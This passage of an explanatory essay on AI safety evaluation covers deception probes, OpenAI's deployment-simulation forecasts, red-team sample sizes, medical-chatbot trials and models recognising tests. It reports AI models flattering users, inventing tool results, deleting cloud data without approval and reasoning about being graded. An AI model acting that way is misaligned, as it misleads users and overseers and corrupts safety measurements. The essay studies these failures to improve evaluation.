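Roleplaying supplies 93% of the combined examples, so the 0.722 mostly reflects that dataset. Bajwa and Poesio attribute the difference to format. In AI Liar, as in the training data, the honest and deceptive versions have identical answers and differ only in the system prompt. In Roleplaying, the system prompt is the same and the answers differ. The high score on AI Liar therefore shows only that the probes work on new topics in a familiar format, not that they detect deception in general. The best probe also differed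 between datasets, so someone who had to choose one in advance might have done worse.

*Rift* (2026) trained a lie detector on one subject, such as geography, and it had a perfect AUC on science and history. Every lie in the study came from the same role-play instructions, and every honest answer came from a short, direct question. The paper acknowledges that the detector may have learned to recognise the instructions. The seemingly external test changed only the subject, so it could not rule this out.

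Bajwa and Poesio also trained probes to recognise high-stakes conversations, and the AUCs fell by 0.20 to 0.28 on real conversations. Earlier probes on a model with 70 billion parameters, about nine times larger than theirs, had done much better on the same unfamiliar data, scoring about 0.96 for both deception in Roleplaying and high stakes. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that larger models represent these concepts more clearly. Size probably doesn't fully explain the high-stakes result, because when the earlier researchers compared model sizes, the AUC rose only from 0.887 with 8 billion parameters to 0.916 with 70 billion.

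The small model's activations may contain much of the necessary information. Using another version of Llama-3.1-8B's deception data, Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on Roleplaying and tested it on three unfamiliar datasets. Its AUCs were 0.606, 0.706 and 0.874. Probes trained directly on those datasets reached 0.869, 0.936 and 0.950, so the activations contained information that separates honest answers from deceptive ones, but the original probe had learned the wrong pattern.

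The researchers then tried to find the right pattern without using the new datasets. They broke the Roleplaying activations into 100 components, asked a language model to describe what each seemed to represent, and kept the 19 that it judged most likely to apply elsewhere. Restricting the probe to those components improved its score from 0.706 to 0.881 on one dataset, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on the hardest. When they instead selected components with the help of labelled examples from the hardest dataset, the probe scored 0.832 on it. Most of the remaining loss on that dataset came from not knowing which components to trust, which the Roleplaying data alone did not show.

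## Forecasting a chatbot's misbehaviour before its release

Before a company releases a chatbot, it needs to know how often the chatbot will misbehave once millions of people use it. OpenAI misjudged this in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

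The update had generally scored well on OpenAI's fixed test sets, and most signs from a small live test suggested that users liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' reactions.

This failure came from what the live test measured. The test relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had just added the same kind of rating to its training rewards. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so training could have made the model more flattering, and the flattery could then have improved its ratings in the live test. A change of setting does not explain the failure well, because the people in the test were ordinary ChatGPT users.

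### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI has since developed a method for estimating how often a model will misbehave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, call it deployment simulation. It has five steps:

1. Choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
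2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and add any to the list of behaviours to track.
4. Fix the grading instructions for each behaviour, and have a grader (here another AI model) apply them to the new replies. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same instructions to real replies and compare the two rates.

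If the grader flags 20 of 200,000 replayed replies for harassment, for example, the forecast is 10 per 100,000.

Each kind of request appears in these conversations about as often as users make it, so evaluators don't need to reweight the results unless users' requests change. Models also classify the replayed conversations as tests about as rarely as they do live ones. The last step is an external validation of the forecast, because real traffic can show that the forecast was wrong.

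The method covers one reply at a time. The old model wrote the earlier replies in each conversation, and the user never reacts to the new model. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments but found no meaningful improvement.

The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations with four versions of GPT-5, from August 2025 to March 2026. All came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample excludes business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts may not hold for those uses.

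They tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine were mostly forms of deception, such as the model claiming to have finished work it had not done. Sycophancy was not a separate category, so the method would have caught GPT-4o's problem only if someone had tracked it or the search in step 3 had found it.

### How the forecasts turned out

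The most careful test was for GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026. The researchers registered forecasts before the release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The new forecasts were therefore blind, though not made entirely before the release. The researchers made their forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 only in retrospect.

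These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, in flagged replies per 100,000:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real use | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing or misstating tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

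The forecast for inventing or misstating tool results was a clear success. The rate more than tripled, and the simulation predicted almost exactly that.

The forecast's worst failure was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast implied that this behaviour would nearly disappear, but it became three times as common, and the real rate was 21 times the forecast.

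#### Predicting the direction of change

OpenAI also tests new models on hard prompts taken from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Williams and colleagues compared the two methods on nine kinds of harmful content across three releases. In 13 cases, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and the hard prompts did so in 7.

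The two methods disagreed in five of the 13 cases, and the simulation was right each time. Three of those five cases concerned extremist content, where every model had a perfect score on the hard prompts, so the scores could not predict a change in either direction. Without these three cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 and the hard prompts in 7.

For changes smaller than a factor of 1.5, the simulation was right in 8 of 14 cases and the hard prompts in 9, neither much better than a coin toss. Errors on small changes matter less for safety, but a company doesn't know before release which changes will be large.

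#### Predicting the rate

Across the three releases, the forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a log scale, which compares rates by their ratios. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a behaviour with a true rate of 15 per 100,000 would typically have a forecast of about 10 or 22.

These figures are less impressive than they look, because some behaviours are always much more common than others. GPT-5.4 fabricated facts in more than 300 of every 100,000 replies but produced extremist content in fewer than five. Any forecast that ranks the common behaviours above the rare ones will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the log-scale correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that assumes every rate stays the same as for GPT-5.2.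 Both forecasts had a median error of a factor of about 1.5.

In the researchers' main statistical test, the simulation also showed no overall advantage over assuming unchanged rates (p = 0.66). The test scored each forecast by how improbable the observed number of flagged replies was under that forecast. The simulation scored better for 11 of the 20 behaviours but slightly worse on average.

This average depended heavily on a few common behaviours. The simulation gained a lot from its forecast of invented tool results and lost about as much on fabricated facts. Without fabricated facts, it would have done better on average than the method it was compared with. The test is therefore weak evidence against simulation, but it does not support the claim that simulation forecasts rates better in general.

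The simulation predicted rates more accurately than an assumption of no change for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. This difference is partly to be expected, since assuming no change can't be far wrong when a rate changes little.

The simulation's forecasts were more accurate than rates estimated from the hard prompts for six of nine kinds of content (p = 0.047). The researchers do not treat this result as confirmatory because they corrected an error in the hard-prompt estimates after seeing the outcomes. The same comparison using the forecasts registered before release gave a p-value of 0.13.

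### Which kind of shift caused the errors

To find out why forecasts failed, Williams and colleagues ran the simulation again after the release, this time on conversations that users had had with GPT-5.4. That gives three rates to compare:

| | Who wrote the replies | Whose conversations | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.2's users | Simulated |
| Rerun | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's users | Simulated |
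| Outcome | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's users | Real |

Only the conversations change between the forecast and the rerun, and only the environment changes between the rerun and the outcome. The total error therefore splits into covariate shift and conditional shift, just as the gap between a trial and a hospital does. The researchers measure errors as ratios, so the two parts multiply instead of adding:

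$$\frac{\text{outcome}}{\text{forecast}} = \underbrace{\frac{\text{rerun}}{\text{forecast}}}_{\text{covariate shift}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\text{outcome}}{\text{rerun}}}_{\text{conditional shift}}.$$

Here too, the two parts can cancel out. If the forecast and the outcome are both 10 per 100,000, the forecast looks perfect even if the rerun gives 20.

For GPT-5.4, differences between the simulated and real environments caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from ChatGPT's, which they have since corrected.

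Covariate shift may have a larger effect in other releases. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 came out only a few months apart, and people used them in much the same product. A new feature could change people's requests far more. When the researchers replayed a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 instead of recent ones, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44.

Rates also varied while a single model was in use, and for a typical behaviour this variation was larger than the change from one model to the next. It may not have come from users, because OpenAI updated the model's standing instructions during these periods. Even so, the variation is a reason to replay the most recent conversations available, which the researchers had not done for their main forecasts.

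OpenAI can check its simulated environment before releasing a new model. It can have the current model answer past user conversations again in the simulation, then compare these replies with the originals. If harassment appears in 5 of every 100,000 simulated replies but 10 of every 100,000 real ones, the simulation underestimates harassment even for the current model.

#### Simulating the tools

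The environment is hardest to copy when the model works as an agent. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task to read files, run programs or contact other computers, and the results depend on the state of the systems it uses at the time. Testing an unreleased model on the live systems would be dangerous because it could delete data or leak secrets.

Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools' responses instead. They tested this on tasks from OpenAI employees' use of Codex, the company's coding agent. A judge, also a language model, was shown one real and one simulated ending to each task and had to pick the real one. At first it picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. With these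 additions, the judge picked the simulated ending 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

This result may be somewhat too favourable because the researchers tuned the simulator against the same kind of judge, although they strengthened the judge as they went. Realistic-looking endings can also contain misbehaviour at the wrong rate. The researchers checked for this by simulating GPT-5.4 on its own coding tasks, and found rates of misaligned behaviour similar to those in real use.

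### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI publishes a safety report, called a system card, with each major model, and several of these contain forecasts. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) calls the forecasting method experimental and warns that its estimates are sometimes significantly biased.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) tries to remove some of that bias by simulating both the old and new models on the same conversations and forecasting the change between them. If the simulation misses half the cases of some behaviour for both models, the error cancels out of the ratio of their rates. This doesn't help if the simulation distorts only one model's behaviour.

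For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, the card forecasts that disallowed sexual content will rise by 40%, to 0.07% of replies, and that harmful replies about mental health will fall by roughly 40%. It counts a change as significant at the 10% level and does not correct for testing many behaviours. With 20 behaviours, about two would pass by chance if nothing had changed.

The card also reports that the simulation's estimates of GPT-5.5's real rates were off by a median factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. These figures measure only the error from the environment. They do not show how accurate the forecasts for GPT-5.6 would be, because the new model's users might ask for different things.

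OpenAI did not check its published forecasts for GPT-5.5 against what happened. It says in the GPT-5.6 card that the simulation had changed too much since then for a fair comparison, and that it will make such checks a priority. The changes may have been large. The harassment forecast fell from about 56 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.5 to 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the GPT-5.6 card does not list harassment among the significant differences between the two models, so most of the drop probably comes from changes in how OpenAI measured it.

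OpenAI partially checked the simulation against its employees' real coding tasks. The simulation had predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously misaligned actions, such as deleting cloud data without approval, more often than GPT-5.5. When OpenAI monitored employees' use of the new model, it saw an increase that it describes as similar in size to the predicted one.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) also includes a forecast for employees' coding tasks. In 54,218 simulated tasks, the monitor flagged 34 seriously misaligned actions by GPT-6 Astra and 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol, a difference too large to be chance. OpenAI cautions that the result does not directly measure safety for outside users. The forecasting section does not report how the GPT-5.6 forecasts for ChatGPT turned out.

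### What hard prompts measure

Hard prompts did worse than the simulation at predicting changes, but OpenAI does not design them to estimate how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use. OpenAI states in the GPT-5.6 card that error rates on these prompts do not represent average traffic. The figures that Williams and colleagues report for GPT-5.4 show how different the two can be:

| Content | Failures on hard prompts | Flagged in real use, per 100,000 replies |
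|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 |

Anyone who took 16.9% as the real rate of violent content would overestimate it by a factor of more than 1,200. People usually worry that safety tests will underestimate misbehaviour. The hard prompts did underestimate it for extremism and non-violent wrongdoing, where GPT-5.4 failed none of them but still failed with some real users.

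The order of the categories also differs. Sexual content was the most common of the five in real use but third on the hard prompts. How often a behaviour occurs depends on both how often users ask for it and how often the model complies, and selected prompts don't measure how often users ask.

Williams and colleagues tried to convert the scores into real rates by fitting a line, on a log scale, to the results for three earlier models. For non-violent wrongdoing, they estimated a rate of 0.7 per 100,000, about a sixteenth of the true rate. A large error is not surprising with only three points for each line.

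OpenAI's hard prompts may also be less useful for comparing models because they come from conversations in which earlier models failed. If chance contributed to some of those failures, a new model will tend to do better on the same prompts even if it is no safer overall.

### Failures too rare for the test

A test can also miss a failure when neither the users nor the environment changes. If a failure occurs independently in a share $p$ of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ conversations is

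$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

A test of one million conversations has about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10 million. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. If each of them had one conversation, the failure would occur about 50 times in the first week after release.

Test conversations can match real use perfectly and still be too few to reveal a rare harmful reply, so news of one soon after a release is not evidence that the conversations were unrepresentative. GPT-4o's sycophancy was a different problem, since it was common enough for OpenAI to notice within days.

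OpenAI writes in its post on deployment simulation that the method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. Misbehaviour has to be more common to be discovered than to be measured once it is known. In the GPT-5.4 study, Williams and colleagues assumed that their search would find anything that occurred at least ten times in the sample of about 700,000 replies. A behaviour has to occur about once in 35,000 replies, or 20 times on average in a sample of that size, to be nearly certain of appearing ten times.

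Little evidence supports the assumption about the search. The researchers found that the search would have discovered calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to show it. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one fairly common behaviour, and the researchers ran it after they knew about that behaviour.

#### How many clean prompts are enough

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how many prompts a model must pass before the result counts as good evidence of safety. The calculation compares an unacceptable failure rate, $p_u$, with an acceptable one, $p_s$. A model with the unacceptable rate passes all $n$ prompts with probability $(1-p_u)^n$, and a model with the acceptable rate does so with probability $(1-p_s)^n$. For a clean result to be good evidence, the first probability must be much smaller than the second.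 If their ratio has to be no more than $\tau$, the number of prompts needed is

$$n \ge \frac{\ln \tau}{\ln\left[(1-p_u)/(1-p_s)\right]}.$$

In the simplest case, the acceptable rate is zero, so a model passes only if it fails on none of the $n$ test prompts. If evaluators want a model that fails on 1% of prompts to have at most a 5% chance of passing, $n$ must be at least $\ln 0.05 / \ln 0.99$, which rounds up to 299. By the same arithmetic, a drug trial of 300 patients has about a 5% chance of missing a side effect that affects 1 in 100.

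Distinguishing an unacceptable rate from one half as large takes more prompts, because the better model fails sometimes too. Kaur gives these numbers:

| Unacceptable failure rate | Clean prompts for a 5% chance of wrongly passing | Clean prompts for 10-to-1 evidence in favour of half that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 460,514 |

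The number of prompts needed rises about tenfold each time the failure rate falls tenfold. For a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, evaluators would need about 30 million conversations in which it doesn't occur.

The AdvBench collection of harmful requests has 520 prompts. That is enough to detect a failure rate of 1% but not 0.1%, because a model with the lower rate would have a 59% chance of passing all 520. Kaur calculates that if a model passes them all, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate for prompts of that kind is 0.57%.

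These calculations assume that the prompts are independent. In practice, authors often write several versions of the same request, and a model that refuses one is likely to refuse the others. If the prompts come in groups of $m$ with a correlation of $\rho$ within each group, they carry roughly as much information as

$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts are worth about 274, slightly fewer than the 299 needed for a failure rate of 1%.

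As with held-out patients, using a larger sample of test prompts does not solve the problem of distribution shift. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real chatbot requests and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real requests. But most of the real requests were ordinary, so the comparison does not show how well the benchmarks represent requests from people trying to cause harm.

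#### Looking where failures are likely

Evaluators can find rare failures more efficiently by searching for them. In red-teaming, experts or AI models repeatedly try to make a model misbehave. Kaur gives an invented example in which a red-teaming campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the unacceptable failure rate is 0.1% and the acceptable rate is 0.05%, withstanding one such campaign is as much evidence of a model's safety as passing about 4,400 random prompts.

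A campaign of attacks provides evidence about whether a model is safe only if its success rate differs between safe and unsafe models. A campaign that succeeded against 90% of both would provide no evidence either way. Companies usually report only how often attacks succeed against the model they are testing, which is not enough to work out how much evidence a failed attack provides.

Red-teaming can show that a failure is possible, but not how often users will encounter it. Williams and colleagues suggest estimating the rate by sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for this afterwards. Suppose a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, and only in those about one subject, which make up 1 in 10,000. Within that subject, it occurs once in 1,000 conversations, so a sample of 10,000 of them would contain about ten cases. Multiplying the failure rate in the sample by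 the subject's share of all conversations gives the overall rate.

Replaying old conversations to forecast a new model's failures uses the same reweighting that researchers use to apply a trial's results to a different mix of patients. It has the same weakness, which is that evaluators have to know which conversations to sample more heavily. If a failure depends on a feature that only the new model has, old conversations may not trigger it, however many of them the evaluators replay.

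## Medical chatbots tested with real users

OpenAI's simulations estimate how often a chatbot will write a bad reply, but not how its replies affect the people who read them. With medical advice, the effect depends on the model's medical knowledge, what users tell the chatbot, and how they interpret its answers. Researchers can measure this effect as they would a drug's, in a trial that randomly assigns some people to use the chatbot and others to go without it.

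### The Oxford trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this kind with 1,298 adults in the UK. The Oxford-led team released the paper as a preprint in 2025, and *Nature Medicine* published it in February 2026.

Each participant read up to two of ten scenarios about someone with symptoms, such as a persistent headache. They then chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. The study had four arms with 600 responses each. In three arms, participants used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ (which searches the internet before it answers). The control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

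Three doctors drafted the scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the best course of action for each. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. A response counted as correct if it named at least one condition on their combined list.

The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models:

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
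|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | Below 34.5% | Below 44.2% |
| Control group | At most about 48% | About 43% |

(The control group's scores are estimates based on the published odds ratio and the average for all participants.)

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13). This implies access to a chatbot lowered the share of correct responses by about 13 percentage points. Access made no clear difference to the choice of action, although the trial could have missed a change of a few points either way. The control group could search the internet, so the result does not show that a chatbot is worse than no help.

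*AI medical chatbots* (Salisbury, 2026) compares the gap between the models' scores and their users' scores to the gap between a drug's effects in a test tube and in patients. Part of the gap in naming conditions may come from the scoring, because participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, and a model that lists several has more chances to match one. The choice of action does not have this problem, because models and participants each pick a single option. On that measure, the gap was about 20 points for GPT-4o, but for Llama 3 it was small enough to be due to chance.

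### Where the right answers got lost

A correct answer could be lost at two points. The model might never suggest a relevant condition during the conversation, or it might suggest one that the user then left out of the final response. Bean and colleagues searched the conversations to measure both losses:

| | Model alone named a relevant condition | Model mentioned one to the user | Relevant conditions per final response (95% interval) |
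|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 0.42 to 0.54 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 0.39 to 0.50 |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 0.34 to 0.43 |
| Control group | | | 0.55 to 0.67 |

On average, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, 26 percentage points lower than when they were given the full scenario. To see why, the researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out important information, and in nine of those the user never mentioned any further symptoms.

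Doctors deal with this problem by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between what a patient first says and what a doctor's questions would draw out. It cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis made from the referral letter and the patient's history agreed with the final diagnosis in 66 cases.

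The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. The chatbot correctly told one to seek emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room.

The second loss was at least as large as the first. Fewer than 34.5% of users' final responses included a relevant condition, so at least half of the users whose chatbot had mentioned one left it out. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions users listed in their final responses, 38.7% were correct, which is little better than if they had picked at random from the chatbot's suggestions.

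Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition more often than the other models, but its users listed the fewest relevant conditions. A company that chose a model by how well it performed without users, or even by what it wrote to users, might not have chosen the one that helped users most.

### Why the usual tests missed the problem

Bean and colleagues checked whether two cheaper kinds of test would have predicted these results. One used 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios, taken from MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing exam questions. The models usually scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for people, but these scores were largely unrelated to how well participants did with the same model on the same condition. In several cases a model scored more than 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%.

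No split of the exam questions could have revealed this. Every question, including those held out, supplies the facts needed to answer it, and the score depends only on the model's answer. Holding out a whole medical specialty wouldn't change that, so the score can't reflect a patient leaving out a symptom or ignoring good advice. In the trial, the medical problem stayed the same but the model got its information through a user, which is a form of conditional shift.

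The other test replaced the participants with GPT-4o, which played a patient with no medical knowledge, consulted one of the three chatbots and answered the same two questions. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right action 57.3% of the time, both higher than the rates for the real participants.

Simulated scores also poorly predicted which scenarios people would find hard. A regression slope of 1 would mean that human scores rose point for point with simulated ones. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for choosing an action. For naming conditions, they were close to zero or negative, although the margins of error were wide with only ten scenarios per model.

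The slopes for the choice of action were low partly because the simulated patients' scores varied more than the human scores. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patients were right either every time or never. With scores this spread out, the slope would have been below 1 even if both groups had found the same scenarios hard. But the all-or-nothing results are still a problem, because real users with the same symptoms and the same chatbot often reach different decisions.

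### How far the result can be trusted

The participants used the chatbots between August and October 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced all three. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but consider it unclear whether people using them would do better too. More medical knowledge could improve the choice of action, which the models often got wrong even on their own. It could do little for naming conditions, where the models alone already scored 94.9%. To help users name conditions more accurately, a newer model would have to ask better questions or give answers that are easier to use.

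Another objection is that the participants had no symptoms. A real patient can answer questions that a written scenario doesn't cover and has more reason to take care, but may be frightened or in pain. Bean and colleagues also paid each participant only £2.25, which may have encouraged some to rush.

Both concerns apply to the control group too, so neither explains by itself why that group did better. They could still have affected the chatbot users more, because describing someone else's symptoms in a conversation may take more effort than typing a few words into a search engine. The study was also limited by having only ten scenarios. The published intervals account for chance differences between responses, but ten other medical problems might have given a different result.

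### Newer studies

As of early December 2026, no published trial appears to have repeated the comparison of model, users and control group with a stronger model, so it is unknown whether the gap has narrowed. Several newer studies cover parts of the question.

*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) studied unpaid participants with real symptoms. The Google team randomly assigned 13,917 US Fitbit users to one of five versions of a chatbot built on its Gemini models. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most chatbots do. The other four asked the user further questions, either the standard ones that doctors learn or ones the model chose. The researchers then checked whether the chatbot's five suggested diagnoses included the one the participant reported getting from a clinician.

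All four interviewing versions did better than the user-led one, with accuracy about 28% higher on average. The two that asked standard questions were right 77.5% of the time and the two that chose their own questions were right 72.1% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. The improvement from interviewing supports the idea that much of the first loss in the Oxford trial came from what users left out, and that a chatbot can recover some of it by asking.

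The comparison is weaker than its size suggests. About 40,000 people enrolled, but only 13,917 completed a conversation, and 1,228 of those reported a clinician's diagnosis. If a long interview made impatient users give up, the remaining users in each group may no longer have been comparable. The study also scored the chatbot's list of diagnoses rather than what users concluded from it, and it had no group without a chatbot. Its result of 72% to 78% is therefore more comparable to the 69% of Oxford conversations in which the model mentioned a relevant condition than to the users' 34.5%.

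In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) had 100 patients at a Boston clinic talk to AMIE, a medical chatbot built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, before an urgent appointment. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its top three included it in 75%. The study had no control group, and clinic staff had already excluded anyone who needed emergency care. A doctor also watched every conversation and corrected errors with the patient afterwards, so the results are weak evidence of what would happen when people use a chatbot alone at home.

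Tests without users can also underestimate how well chatbots perform. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* gave OpenAI's health chatbot 60 scenarios written by clinicians, and the chatbot recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) blame the exam-style format, which forced the chatbot to choose one of four letters and kept it from asking questions. They retested five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 17 scenarios, both in that format and with messages written as a patient might write them. Their study had no human users either, so it can't show whether people would give the models the necessary information or follow their advice.

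Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* is the registry entry for a much larger completed trial, with 6,360 adults. Each judged one of 48 scenarios unaided, then again with either a DeepSeek model or a search engine. The researchers also gave the same scenarios to 33 doctors and to the models alone. The results do not seem to have been published yet.

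One of the trial's exclusion rules could bias its comparison. The researchers excluded search-group participants who finished in under three minutes and chatbot-group participants who finished in under six. Different limits make sense because chatbot conversations take longer, but the difference could remove a larger share of careless participants from one group than from the other.

### Other users and other models

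*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends treating a single trial as evidence about one configuration of users, task, setting and model version, and not about AI in general. By that standard, the Oxford trial shows only that access to three 2024 models made UK adults about 13 percentage points less likely to name a relevant condition in ten written scenarios than adults using their usual resources. Applying this result to patients with real symptoms, or to a current model, requires more evidence.

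Under the guidelines, researchers should keep the model version fixed, because an update would change the treatment during the trial. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial whose researchers froze the chatbot before enrolling any patients. The trial's main outcomes were consultation length, care coordination and ease of communication, not the patients' own judgements. Freezing the model makes the result easier to interpret, but companies keep updating the chatbots that people use outside trials.

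To study effects that vary between users, the guidelines recommend choosing subgroups in advance, for example by skill or experience with AI, and recruiting enough people to compare them. The Oxford trial was small for this purpose. If half its participants were experienced chatbot users, the difference in effect between the halves would have had to be about 13 points, as large as the average effect, for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The Chinese trial could detect a difference of about 7 points if its two arms were equal in size.

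The guidelines also recommend repeating studies with new participants, noting that replications in the social and behavioural sciences typically find effects less than half as large as the originals. (Nobody has yet checked whether following the guidelines improves research.) None of these chatbot trials appears to have found an effect that varies between users and then confirmed that variation in a second sample.

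Breda and colleagues also collected symptom reports from a second sample of 1,509 people on a general US survey panel, whose illnesses differed considerably from those of the Fitbit users. The AI's five suggestions included the reported diagnosis in 72.6% of cases, compared with 77.7% among the Fitbit users. Its accuracy was therefore fairly similar in the new population, but this test did not examine whether interviewing helps some users more than others.

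## AI models that recognise a test

The participants in the Oxford trial knew they were in a study, and some may have behaved differently because of it, which is known as the Hawthorne effect. Patients in a drug trial, for example, might take their pills more regularly because researchers are watching, though the drug itself can't respond to being in a trial. Like extra check-ups, the change in behaviour leaves the estimated treatment effect unchanged if it helps both arms equally.

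In a safety test, the AI model takes the place of the drug, but unlike a drug it may recognise the test and behave differently. Evaluators also tend to report a single failure rate rather than a difference between two arms, so the change in behaviour does not cancel out. If a model fails on 1% of test prompts but would have failed on 5% had it not recognised the test, the reported rate is too low by a factor of five. Comparing two models on the same test removes this error only if both react to the test in the same way.

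A model may be able to identify a test when asked, yet never reason about it unprompted. It may also reason about being tested without changing its behaviour. Researchers therefore measure the ability, the unprompted reasoning and the effect on behaviour separately.

### Recognition with and without a question

Williams and colleagues measured the first two for GPT-5.2. They measured the ability by giving complete transcripts to a fresh copy of the model and asking whether each came from ordinary use or a test. They measured unprompted reasoning by having AI monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. One monitor looked for explicit reasoning about being in an alignment test, and the other for "metagaming", a broader category covering any reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or oversee the model's work.

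| Source of transcripts | Classed as a test when asked | Metagaming | Explicit reasoning about an alignment test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 61.9% | 26.8% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 76.0% | 1.2% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 29.1% | 0% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.9% | 1.5% | 0% |
| OpenAI's private question set | 98.9% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.12% | 0.018% |
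| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.076% | 0.007% |

The first two measures can differ widely, as they did on the mathematics problems. GPT-5.2 identified almost all of these problems as tests when asked, but it reasoned about oversight in only 1.5% of its attempts. The detector also had an advantage, because it had the finished transcript and the model had only what had happened so far.

The detector relied mostly on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called solution.py. Real users sometimes write prompts like these too, and many of the real conversations it mistook for tests seem to have come from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that if the task itself makes a model suspicious, and users bring the same tasks, the model will be just as suspicious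 in real use. The test then still represents deployment, unless the model is also reacting to features that appear only in tests.

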